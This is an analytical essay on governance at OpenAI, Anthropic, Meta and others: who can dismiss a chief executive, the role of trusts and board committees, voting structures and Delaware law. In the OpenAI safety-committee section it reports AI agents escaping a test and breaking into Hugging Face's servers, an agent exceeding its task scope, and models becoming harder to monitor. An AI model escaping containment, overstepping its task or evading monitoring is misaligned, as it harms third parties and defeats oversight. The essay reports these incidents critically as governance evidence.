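There is little evidence about which of these people Altman chose. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Altman selected the current board himself, but gives no source. The texts shown at the *Musk v. Altman* trial cover only November 2023, when Altman discussed candidates with Microsoft, and even then he had to accept Summers. The nonprofit's directors elect new directors, so Altman has formally had one vote among several since March 2024. All the other directors except D'Angelo joined after Altman's reinstatement, so they count as co-opted by the measure described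 earlier.

OpenAI's directors may hesitate to dismiss Altman even if they aren't loyal to him, because they all know that three of the four directors who dismissed him in 2023 lost their seats within days.

### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation should "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science, with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). OpenAI argued it had to restructure to raise the money it needed.

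Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October. Under Delaware law, she represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on October 28.

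The directors may have sincerely believed that a rich, independent charity would do more good than a nonprofit trying to supervise a huge business. Still, OpenAI had proposed to end the oversight that its previous board had used against Altman, and that oversight survived only because outsiders intervened.

### What the documents allow

The Foundation controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of shares called Class N. The main terms are in the company's charter and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

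| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Lasts only while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board | Other shareholders can remove some too |
| Halt the release of a model | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Unpublished documents define the details |
| Sell the company or change its mission | The company, with the Foundation's written approval | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it approves |
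| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The Foundation can replace directors who refuse |

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, that is three directors, and the Foundation would choose their replacements. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use this power against directors who put the mission first.

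Microsoft held about 27% of the company when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. At those stakes, employees and other investors could not reach a two-thirds vote without either Microsoft or the Foundation. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors in 2023, but it could now help remove some of them.

Under the published terms, the Foundation has no direct right to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to act through the company's directors, and the two boards share most of their members. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, which brings it to eleven directors if the ten already named are all still there. The company's board has nine, because Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's. If six Foundation directors, including Kolter and Christiano, wanted Altman out, only four of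 them could vote on the company's board, one short of a majority. But the six could replace the company directors who disagreed, if a simple majority is enough at the Foundation. The Foundation's power to remove directors would therefore matter most in a close vote, when the two directors who sit only on its board could decide the outcome.

The charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. On everything else they balance the two, as directors of any public benefit corporation do, whereas in 2023 the mission came first in every decision.

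Dismissing Altman could fall under either rule. If he had misreported a safety review, the directors could reasonably treat his dismissal as a safety matter and disregard the cost to shareholders. If he had misled them about an investment, they would probably have to weigh that cost. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never explained publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. The directors of 2023 cited a general lack of candor, which included both kinds of incident. Their successors, facing a similar complaint, might need legal advice to decide which rule applied.

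The attorneys general imposed other conditions. Most of the company's directors must be independent, though the company's board decides who qualifies. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, but it had not published the first by September 2026. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's compliance chief helps provide that training.

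The restructuring also gave the Foundation much more to lose. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and close to $200 billion by September 2026. If a dismissal halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $100 billion that it could otherwise spend on charity. It also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the Foundation favor speed over caution. For the same reason, the Foundation may be less willing to dismiss a chief executive whom investors like.

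### The committee that can stop a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

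The committee has delayed releases. Kolter, who chairs it, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information and its questions had caused a delay. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This testimony is the best public evidence that the Foundation's directors do more than approve what management proposes. However, it came from the committee's own chair, and nobody has published which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee had its powers before the restructuring, so the delays may have happened under the old structure. Even if management accepts a short delay, it might resist a long one.

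OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company said, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the problem was that the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI presented this as the company's own choice, so we cannot count it as a use of the committee's veto. If management made the decision alone, it is evidence that Altman's company will sometimes hold back a release without being forced to.

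A veto over releases is also less useful when a model does harm before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Around 700 agents took part. On June 27 OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

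The committee's job includes overseeing how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better safeguards if it had known about the earlier problems. Not For Private Gain, which gives this account of the incident, says nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard of those problems. OpenAI had the committee oversee the investigation afterward.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the company, though it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The Foundation's board has the last word if they disagree,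 so the committee's colleagues on that board could demand more help if the committee needs it.

Not For Private Gain opposes the restructuring and so would probably look hard for failures, but it judged or presumed that OpenAI was complying with most of the conditions. Its most serious doubts were about the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions and about the resources OpenAI gave the Foundation.

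The rules may have changed since then. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. The version then in force, from April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment.

### Who tells the directors what is happening

The old board's main complaint was that Altman kept it badly informed. The 2025 conditions deal with this partly by giving Kolter the right to attend the company's board meetings and to receive whatever its directors regularly receive, and any further safety information they get. But if management leaves something out of the directors' papers, Kolter will not see it either.

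Christiano may have other ways of finding out. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research group and advised the US government's AI testing center. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee in September 2026. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it. This makes him the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, and the attorneys general had required OpenAI to have a second by late October. He still works for the government center and has promised to stay out of the center's model evaluations and its work on OpenAI.

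Knowing whom to ask helps only if those people are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons.

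The researchers gave different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

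They also denied leaking to The Information, a news site, which had reported in September that a new technique made OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of models like Astra was becoming harder to follow.

The dismissals are hard to judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A researcher who is right about a danger can still mishandle confidential material, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. OpenAI may have had good reasons for not publishing details about former employees, but outsiders cannot check its account without them.

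On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed first to the Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and that nobody knew where the line was anymore. The three had an interest in presenting their dismissals as a threat to everyone, but the fear they describe is plausible whatever the real reason they were dismissed. Employees who do not know why a colleague lost his job may decide it is safer not to talk to METR.

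Directors who doubt the chief executive need other sources of information. In 2023 the directors relied on Sutskever, who relied on Murati, and their evidence was thin. Well-informed researchers and an outside evaluator could give a future board a much stronger case, or convince it that its doubts were mistaken. The letter does not establish that the researchers could not reach the committee while they worked at OpenAI.

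### Fewer possible successors

OpenAI lost several senior managers in 2026. *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Verge, lists among them Fidji Simo, who ran much of the business and stepped down in July after a medical leave; Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, who left after eight months; and Brad Lightcap, the longtime chief operating officer. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced his departure that summer.

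Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over much of their work. He took charge of products when Simo went on leave, and then of almost the whole commercial side. He reports only to Altman, who remains chief executive but apparently leaves most daily management to Brockman.

This could make Altman easier to replace, because somebody else already knows how to run the company. But Brockman resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023 and might do so again. A board that dismissed Altman could then lose both him and the person running the business, with fewer experienced managers left to replace them. Parekh thinks the changes are mostly a deliberate simplification before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and nothing suggests that Altman arranged them to protect his job, though they could still make him harder to replace.

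OpenAI has filed for a share listing and aims to complete it in 2027. Once the shares trade publicly, employees will be able to sell them without waiting for an occasional tender offer, so dismissing the chief executive could no longer block their chance to sell by threatening a tender offer, as it did in 2023. A dismissal could still lower the share price, and everyone would see the fall within minutes. New shareholders would be unable to choose most of the company's directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

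Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the paper on Ben & Jerry's, doubts that the terms are permanent. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he told Gioino. He said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure lowers the price investors will pay.

### Whether the new structure is stronger

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025 because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That was an overstatement even then, since the board had tried to do so with the 2023 dismissal. Kolter has since testified that his committee can at least slow the company down.

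Fried has almost the opposite worry. He thinks the Foundation's directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", because investors still cannot replace them. He does not expect the current directors to do "anything crazy", but says a structure must also work with their successors, who may be less congenial. He is right about investors, but staff and Microsoft also constrained the 2023 board, and the new charter does not stop employees from leaving or a partner from hiring them.

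Ellen Aprill considers the outcome stronger than OpenAI's earlier plans, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, but she worries that most of the nonprofit's directors also serve the company. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker. OpenAI says it wanted the overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". Two separate boards would be slower and might quarrel, but the nonprofit's board has to be able to disagree with the company's board in order to check it.

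Goldblatt argues that the public benefit corporation has the opposite of its intended effect at OpenAI. Delaware designed the form for ordinary businesses that want to do some good. If the directors of such a business spend profits on cleaning up a river, the law protects them from shareholders who wanted the money. OpenAI started with a mission that came before profit, so the same protection now covers directors who move away from the mission to make money.

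A Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and Goldblatt also thinks this shields the decisions that most need policing at OpenAI. He adds that a court cannot easily tell whether directors have struck a fair balance, because nobody knows how much profit a company should give up to benefit all of humanity.

The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions partly addresses this criticism, but it covers only decisions that OpenAI treats as safety matters. If its directors came to distrust Altman for some other reason, they might still keep him because his departure would hurt revenue. In 2023 that choice would have been hard to reconcile with a duty to put the mission first, but as directors of a public benefit corporation, they could now defend it as a reasonable balance between the mission and revenue.

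## Anthropic and the companies whose founders hold the votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, control 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else that shareholders decide. Because the Trust's directors are a majority of the board, they have the right to dismiss Amodei despite the founders' voting control.

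In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve new votes for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus of October 26, included the plan. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

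### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
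| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Founder LLC casts its 50.1% with a single share, and issuing more Class A stock does not reduce that percentage (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

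The co-founders own far too little of Anthropic to win a vote with ordinary shares. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the shares and a majority of the votes. According to Lichtenberg, a co-founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how Founder LLC votes.

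In Shleifer and Vishny's model, owning shares discourages a manager from investing wastefully to protect his job, so the founders' gifts would weaken that restraint. But the model assumes that the manager wants more pay, which may not be true of people who are giving away most of their fortunes.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, Founder LLC's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to reelect a director, three do not, and the seventh refuses to choose. If 60% of the Class A votes favor the director, so will 60% of the founders' votes, and the director wins. Ordinary shareholders would then have decided the election, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private. Amazon and Google would still have no say, because they hold Class N stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from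 the final prospectus that they owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock after the offering.

The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the LLC for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors themselves. But the board would also split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. New shareholders probably could not fill all three seats in one year, and the Trust would still elect the other four directors.

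### The trustees and their powers

The Trust has seats for five trustees, and four were filled in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. The trustees elect their successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

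When Bernanke joined, Anthropic called the Trust "an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission". The trustees have no financial stake, which supports that description, but the founders helped select the first trustees, who then began choosing the rest. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

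The company's management also gets early notice of new trustees. Zinner reports that the trustees must tell the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work, but she can serve because the Trust controls most of the board seats, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" exempt from the rule. Notice would give management time to argue against a candidate, but not the power to block one.

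In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trustees have the right expertise, calling the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. This would matter little if the Trust's directors wanted to dismiss a chief executive for lying to them, but more if they disagreed with him about whether a model was dangerous.

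Accounts of what the trustees can do differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says the Trust can block important decisions. Popular AI notes that the prospectus gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be right if the trustees block decisions through the directors they choose. The forum user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reads the pre-offering charter this way. That charter required Anthropic to warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that the Trust's directors could stop them.

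Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule that management must defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has explicit power to halt a release. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a Delaware board can overrule management on anything unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic's directors can therefore stop a release without a special clause, provided they hear about the danger in time. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were two directors chosen by the Trust: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

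### If the Trust's directors wanted a new chief executive

Suppose the four directors whom the Trust elects decide that Dario Amodei has misled them, and want to replace him. Only the seven directors can vote on this. Before the offering, the other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. If the three directors not elected by the Trust all supported him, all four of the Trust's directors would have to vote to replace him.

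An empty seat could therefore keep the chief executive in office. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the Trust had not replaced him by early October. With that seat empty, the vote would be tied three to three and the motion would fail. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He would obviously have one here, but he would not need to break the tie to stay in office.

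Zinner adds that the Trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats. If that approval must come from the founders or their allies, the Trust can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors. The requirement matters much less if the approval comes from a neutral party.

No shareholder could veto the chief executive's dismissal. The founders' 50.1% of the vote would not let them block it, because the board normally appoints and dismisses officers. The employees' Class E stock probably would not let them block it either. Popular AI says the stock carries a vote on specified protections, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Neither description suggests a vote on who runs the company.

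If Meta's board dismissed Mark Zuckerberg, he could replace the board. Amodei and his co-founders could not replace Anthropic's board, so a decision to dismiss Amodei would formally stand. The founders elect only three directors, and under Delaware law, when one class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without giving a reason.

Replacing Dario Amodei as chief executive would be awkward. The board can remove him from the job but not from his seat as a director, which the founders' share controls. Travis Kalanick kept his seat at Uber in much the same way. Daniela Amodei would remain president and chair of the board unless the directors replaced her too. A new chief executive would have to work with both of them.

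Amodei's supporters could then try to persuade the trustees, who can remove the directors they elected. The trustees could replace them with four others who would bring him back. If they decide this by majority vote, as they do when they choose new trustees, three of the four trustees serving in October would be enough. Altman's supporters had no such option at OpenAI in 2023 and had to persuade the directors who had fired him.

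Having trustees above the directors could also help the board stand by a decision under pressure. When OpenAI's directors considered resigning, nobody above them shared their view of the mission and could have appointed others to continue. If Anthropic's directors wavered, the trustees could replace them with people who would uphold the decision. The outcome would depend on how well the four trustees, who have other jobs, understood the dispute, and on whether they had agreed with the decision beforehand.

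Staff could still threaten to leave, and the other co-founders would be well placed to lead them. Anthropic's public endorsement of its founders would also make a dismissal harder to defend. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of a Reuters article, reports that the filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If the directors dismissed a founder months after telling investors that, they would have to explain what had changed.

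If a founder who quits the company must also leave the LLC, resigning in protest would eventually weaken the founders. Five departures would leave only two members, and the founders' share would lapse after 90 days. But a crisis like OpenAI's lasts days, so a threat to resign could succeed long before the founders lost any votes.

Anthropic's board would have more time than OpenAI's did, because it would have a cash reserve and OpenAI's board had nothing comparable. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares alongside it. Its contracts commit it to paying about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That money would cover the payments and leave over $46 billion, even if investors provided nothing more.

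The protection would not last forever, because Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and can pay them only with growing revenue or new capital. Its suppliers also have some leverage. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft bought nonvoting shares in the private sale, and all five sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google could still provide up to $10 billion more in financing and AMD up to $2.5 billion, both subject to conditions. Zinner points out that such contracts give suppliers rights their shares do not, though this doesn't show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

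### From the kill switch to the employees' vote

The Trust used to have less power. In 2023 it elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and it was due to elect a second and then a third as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Unlike most trusts, it exists to serve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. Anthropic described it as an attempt to "fine-tune" corporate governance for the challenges of advanced AI.

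The 2023 design also included what critics called a kill switch. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers, remove its directors or end it without the trustees' consent. There was a case for this, since nobody had tried such a trust before and the trustees might have turned out to be incompetent. But the critics worried that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, replace Anthropic's managers with people who cared only about profit, and sell at a gain after the share price rose.

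By October 2026 the charter no longer let other shareholders override the Trust, loops found. The Class T share could become an ordinary share only if the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any way to abolish the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also private, might limit which directors the Trust can choose.

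Anthropic rewrote its charter again for the public offering. Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. If he is right, that power has passed from investors to the people who work at the company.

Under Delaware's default rules, the founders and employees could not do this. The board has to propose any change to the charter, and a majority of the votes has to approve it. If the change would harm the special rights of one class of stock, that class must also approve it separately. The founders' 50.1% is enough to win the general vote. But the Trust's directors are a majority of the board, and the Trust holds the only Class T share, so it could stop the change at the board or in the class vote, even if employees supported the change.

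Mowshowitz can therefore be right only if Anthropic wrote an exception, such as a clause that cancels the Class T share when both the founders and the employees vote for it. Two details suggest that it did. In a passage that KSL quotes, the filing covers what would happen if the Class T stock went away, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Employees also received a class of stock with no claim on profits and only a few votes, which would make little sense unless those votes mattered.

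The claim is plausible but unproven. How much it matters depends on how many employees would have to agree and how quickly they could vote, and Mowshowitz's summary gives neither. The Trust's directors would have time to appoint a successor and win people over if the process takes six months, but they might not if it takes a week. A high threshold would do little to protect them in a crisis like OpenAI's, where nearly all the staff took the chief executive's side within about a day.

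An employees' vote would at least be less destructive than a walkout, because the staff could get their chief executive back without anyone having to leave. It would also limit the founders, who hold no Class E stock and so could not abolish the Trust alone. But the employees joined a company the founders built, and they own shares in it. They are among the people most likely to support a popular chief executive against the directors.

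### Protection for the mission and for the chief executive

The arrangement makes it very hard for investors to take control of Anthropic. They cannot elect a majority of the directors, and they cannot elect any unless the founders disagree among themselves. A chief executive in that position can refuse profitable business on principle, as Amodei did in the company's dispute with the Defense Department. The structure is also designed to outlast the founders, since the Trust will remain after enough of them leave and their votes disappear.

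DeAngelo and DeAngelo conjectured that founders who feel safe are less likely to make the company depend on them. If they are right, the founders' votes may have another benefit. This applies only partly to Amodei, because his votes protect him from investors but not from the Trust's directors. He might still gain from being hard to replace, though nothing suggests that he has tried to make himself hard to replace.

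Jesse Fried's complaint to Fortune (2026) that the guardians of Ben & Jerry's "couldn't easily be removed" applies fairly well to Anthropic's trustees, who choose one another and cannot be voted out by ordinary shareholders. Their yearly terms help a little, because the trustees can decline to renew a colleague who behaves badly, though they could also do this to one who asks difficult questions.

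Fried worries that guardians will do too much, but at Anthropic the danger that they will do too little seems at least as serious. The trustees work part-time, have no authority over management, and hear about the company mainly from the people they are supposed to oversee. They have the legal power to replace Amodei through their directors, but the structure does little to help them find out whether they should, a problem OpenAI's directors also had in 2023.

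All this is harder to judge because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement or the voting agreement. loops argues that it should publish both because the public has an interest in who controls powerful AI. Employees and investors would also benefit. In a crisis, people who do not know the rules may act on rumors about what the Trust can do.

### Meta, SpaceX and Thinking Machines Lab

At some other AI developers, the founder has enough votes to replace the board. Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through super-voting shares, according to Benzinga. If Meta's board voted to dismiss him, he could, under the usual rule, begin replacing the directors the same day.

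Anthropic's founders hold a smaller majority than Zuckerberg does at Meta, and they hold it jointly. Zuckerberg can decide a vote alone, whereas Amodei needs at least three of his six co-founders to agree with him. Zuckerberg can also elect Meta's whole board, while Anthropic's founders can elect only three directors.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* describes Elon Musk as having significant voting power at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX has two classes of shares with unequal votes. If Musk holds a majority of the votes and can elect the whole board, he is in the same position as Zuckerberg. xAI's staff and investors have even less say, since xAI is only one division of a company whose main business is rockets and satellites.

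News reports in 2025 said that Mira Murati, the founder of Thinking Machines Lab, has a vote as a director that counts for as much as all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other four directors would have one each, so she would win by five to four even if they all voted to dismiss her. Delaware law allows directors to have unequal votes if the company's charter provides for it.

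Murati's voting power on her board is stronger in one respect than a majority of the shares. Her directors could not dismiss her, whereas Zuckerberg's board could validly dismiss him and he would then have to act to reverse the decision. Several of Murati's co-founders still left despite her voting power.

The founders' votes, rather than the companies' dependence on them, therefore stop the boards of Meta and Thinking Machines from dismissing their chief executives. Even if every researcher at Meta wanted a new chief executive and the directors had a perfect successor ready, Zuckerberg could refuse to leave. Staff could pressure him by quitting and investors by selling their shares, but they could not force him out.

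At Anthropic, by contrast, the Trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive regardless of the founders' votes, provided no exception in the charter lets the founders and employees undo the decision. The directors might still hold back because staff and co-founders could damage the company by leaving.

### Unequal votes and share returns

Founders with extra votes are becoming more common. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that went public that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg, who reports the data, writes that big investors have fought unequal voting for years, but that the companies they most want to own especially favor it.

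A second class of stock does not always give the founder control, as Kalanick's case showed. Ritter's figures measure how often companies give some shareholders more votes than others, so founders whom nobody can outvote must be less common than the figures suggest.

Ritter also found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This counts against the view that giving founders extra votes quickly ruins companies.

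It is much weaker evidence that unequal votes make companies better. Founders can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies are the most likely to have unequal votes. Those companies might have done just as well with one vote per share.

The average may also depend on a few enormous successes. If nine out of ten companies match comparable stocks and the tenth beats them by 190 points, the group beats them by an average of 19 points, even though the typical company only matches them.

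Returns also depend on the starting price. Suppose investors would pay $100 for a share in a company whose board could dismiss the founder, but only $90 if it could not. If the founder proves competent and the price rises to $100, investors who bought at $90 earn 11% because their fears did not come true. The more worried they were at the start, the larger this return would be, even if the founder did nothing unusual.

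Three years is a short time to judge a founder who may stay for twenty. Founders who keep control when their companies go public have usually just had a great success, and boards rarely want to dismiss them then. The harm from entrenchment should appear later, when the business has changed or the founder has grown tired of it. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices rise when old founders die suddenly, which fits this pattern, though many of those founders did not have super-voting shares.

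To learn about oversight, a researcher would have to compare how soon companies with and without unequal voting rights replaced founders who began to fail as chief executive. An average over all companies hides these cases because most of the founders were probably doing well. Good returns also cannot show whether a company kept to a public mission.

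## Legal rules and proposals for limiting a chief executive's de facto power

In January 2018, Tesla's board approved a pay plan that could be worth $55.8 billion to Elon Musk. He held 21.9% of the company's shares, too few to choose the directors by himself. Six years later, a Delaware judge ruled that he had still controlled the board's decision, partly because Tesla depended heavily on him.

### Control with a fifth of the votes

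Delaware courts normally leave executive pay to the board and do not ask whether the directors chose wisely. They are stricter when a company makes a deal with a controlling shareholder, who could pressure the directors into accepting bad terms. The defendants may then have to prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the bargaining and the price were fair. The case against Musk therefore depended largely on whether he counted as a controlling shareholder.

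In *Tornetta v. Musk* (McCormick, 2024), the Court of Chancery decided that Musk controlled Tesla, at least for the purposes of his pay award. He held enough shares to win an ordinary shareholder vote if about a third of the other shares voted with him. Three of the other directors, including his brother, were too close to him to be independent. The directors responsible for negotiating the award did little bargaining. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the pay committee, testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Musk proposed the size of the award, and the board seriously considered no other figure until he lowered it himself six months later.

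McCormick also relied on Musk's status as a "superstar CEO". The ruling took its definition from a law article, Hamdani and Kastiel's *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023), which uses the term for a chief executive whom directors and investors believe to be uniquely valuable to the company. Directors who believe this, rightly or wrongly, may defer to the chief executive even if they have no other ties to him, because they fear losing or annoying him.

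Some of the evidence of Musk's dominance dates from long after the board approved his pay plan in January 2018. He named himself "Technoking" of Tesla in 2021, and in 2022 he asked about 50 Tesla engineers to help him evaluate Twitter's staff. These episodes show what the board tolerated after several very successful years, but they are weaker evidence of his power when it approved the plan. The evidence about the pay negotiations is much stronger.

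The directors defended the plan as a way to keep Musk, but they never asked whether it was necessary for that. McCormick found that he had no intention of leaving and had made this clear at the outset. His existing shares would gain more than $10 billion for every $50 billion increase in Tesla's value. The plan did not require him to spend a set amount of time at Tesla. The case suggests that directors may approve an expensive pay plan because they fear the chief executive will leave, even if he never threatens to.

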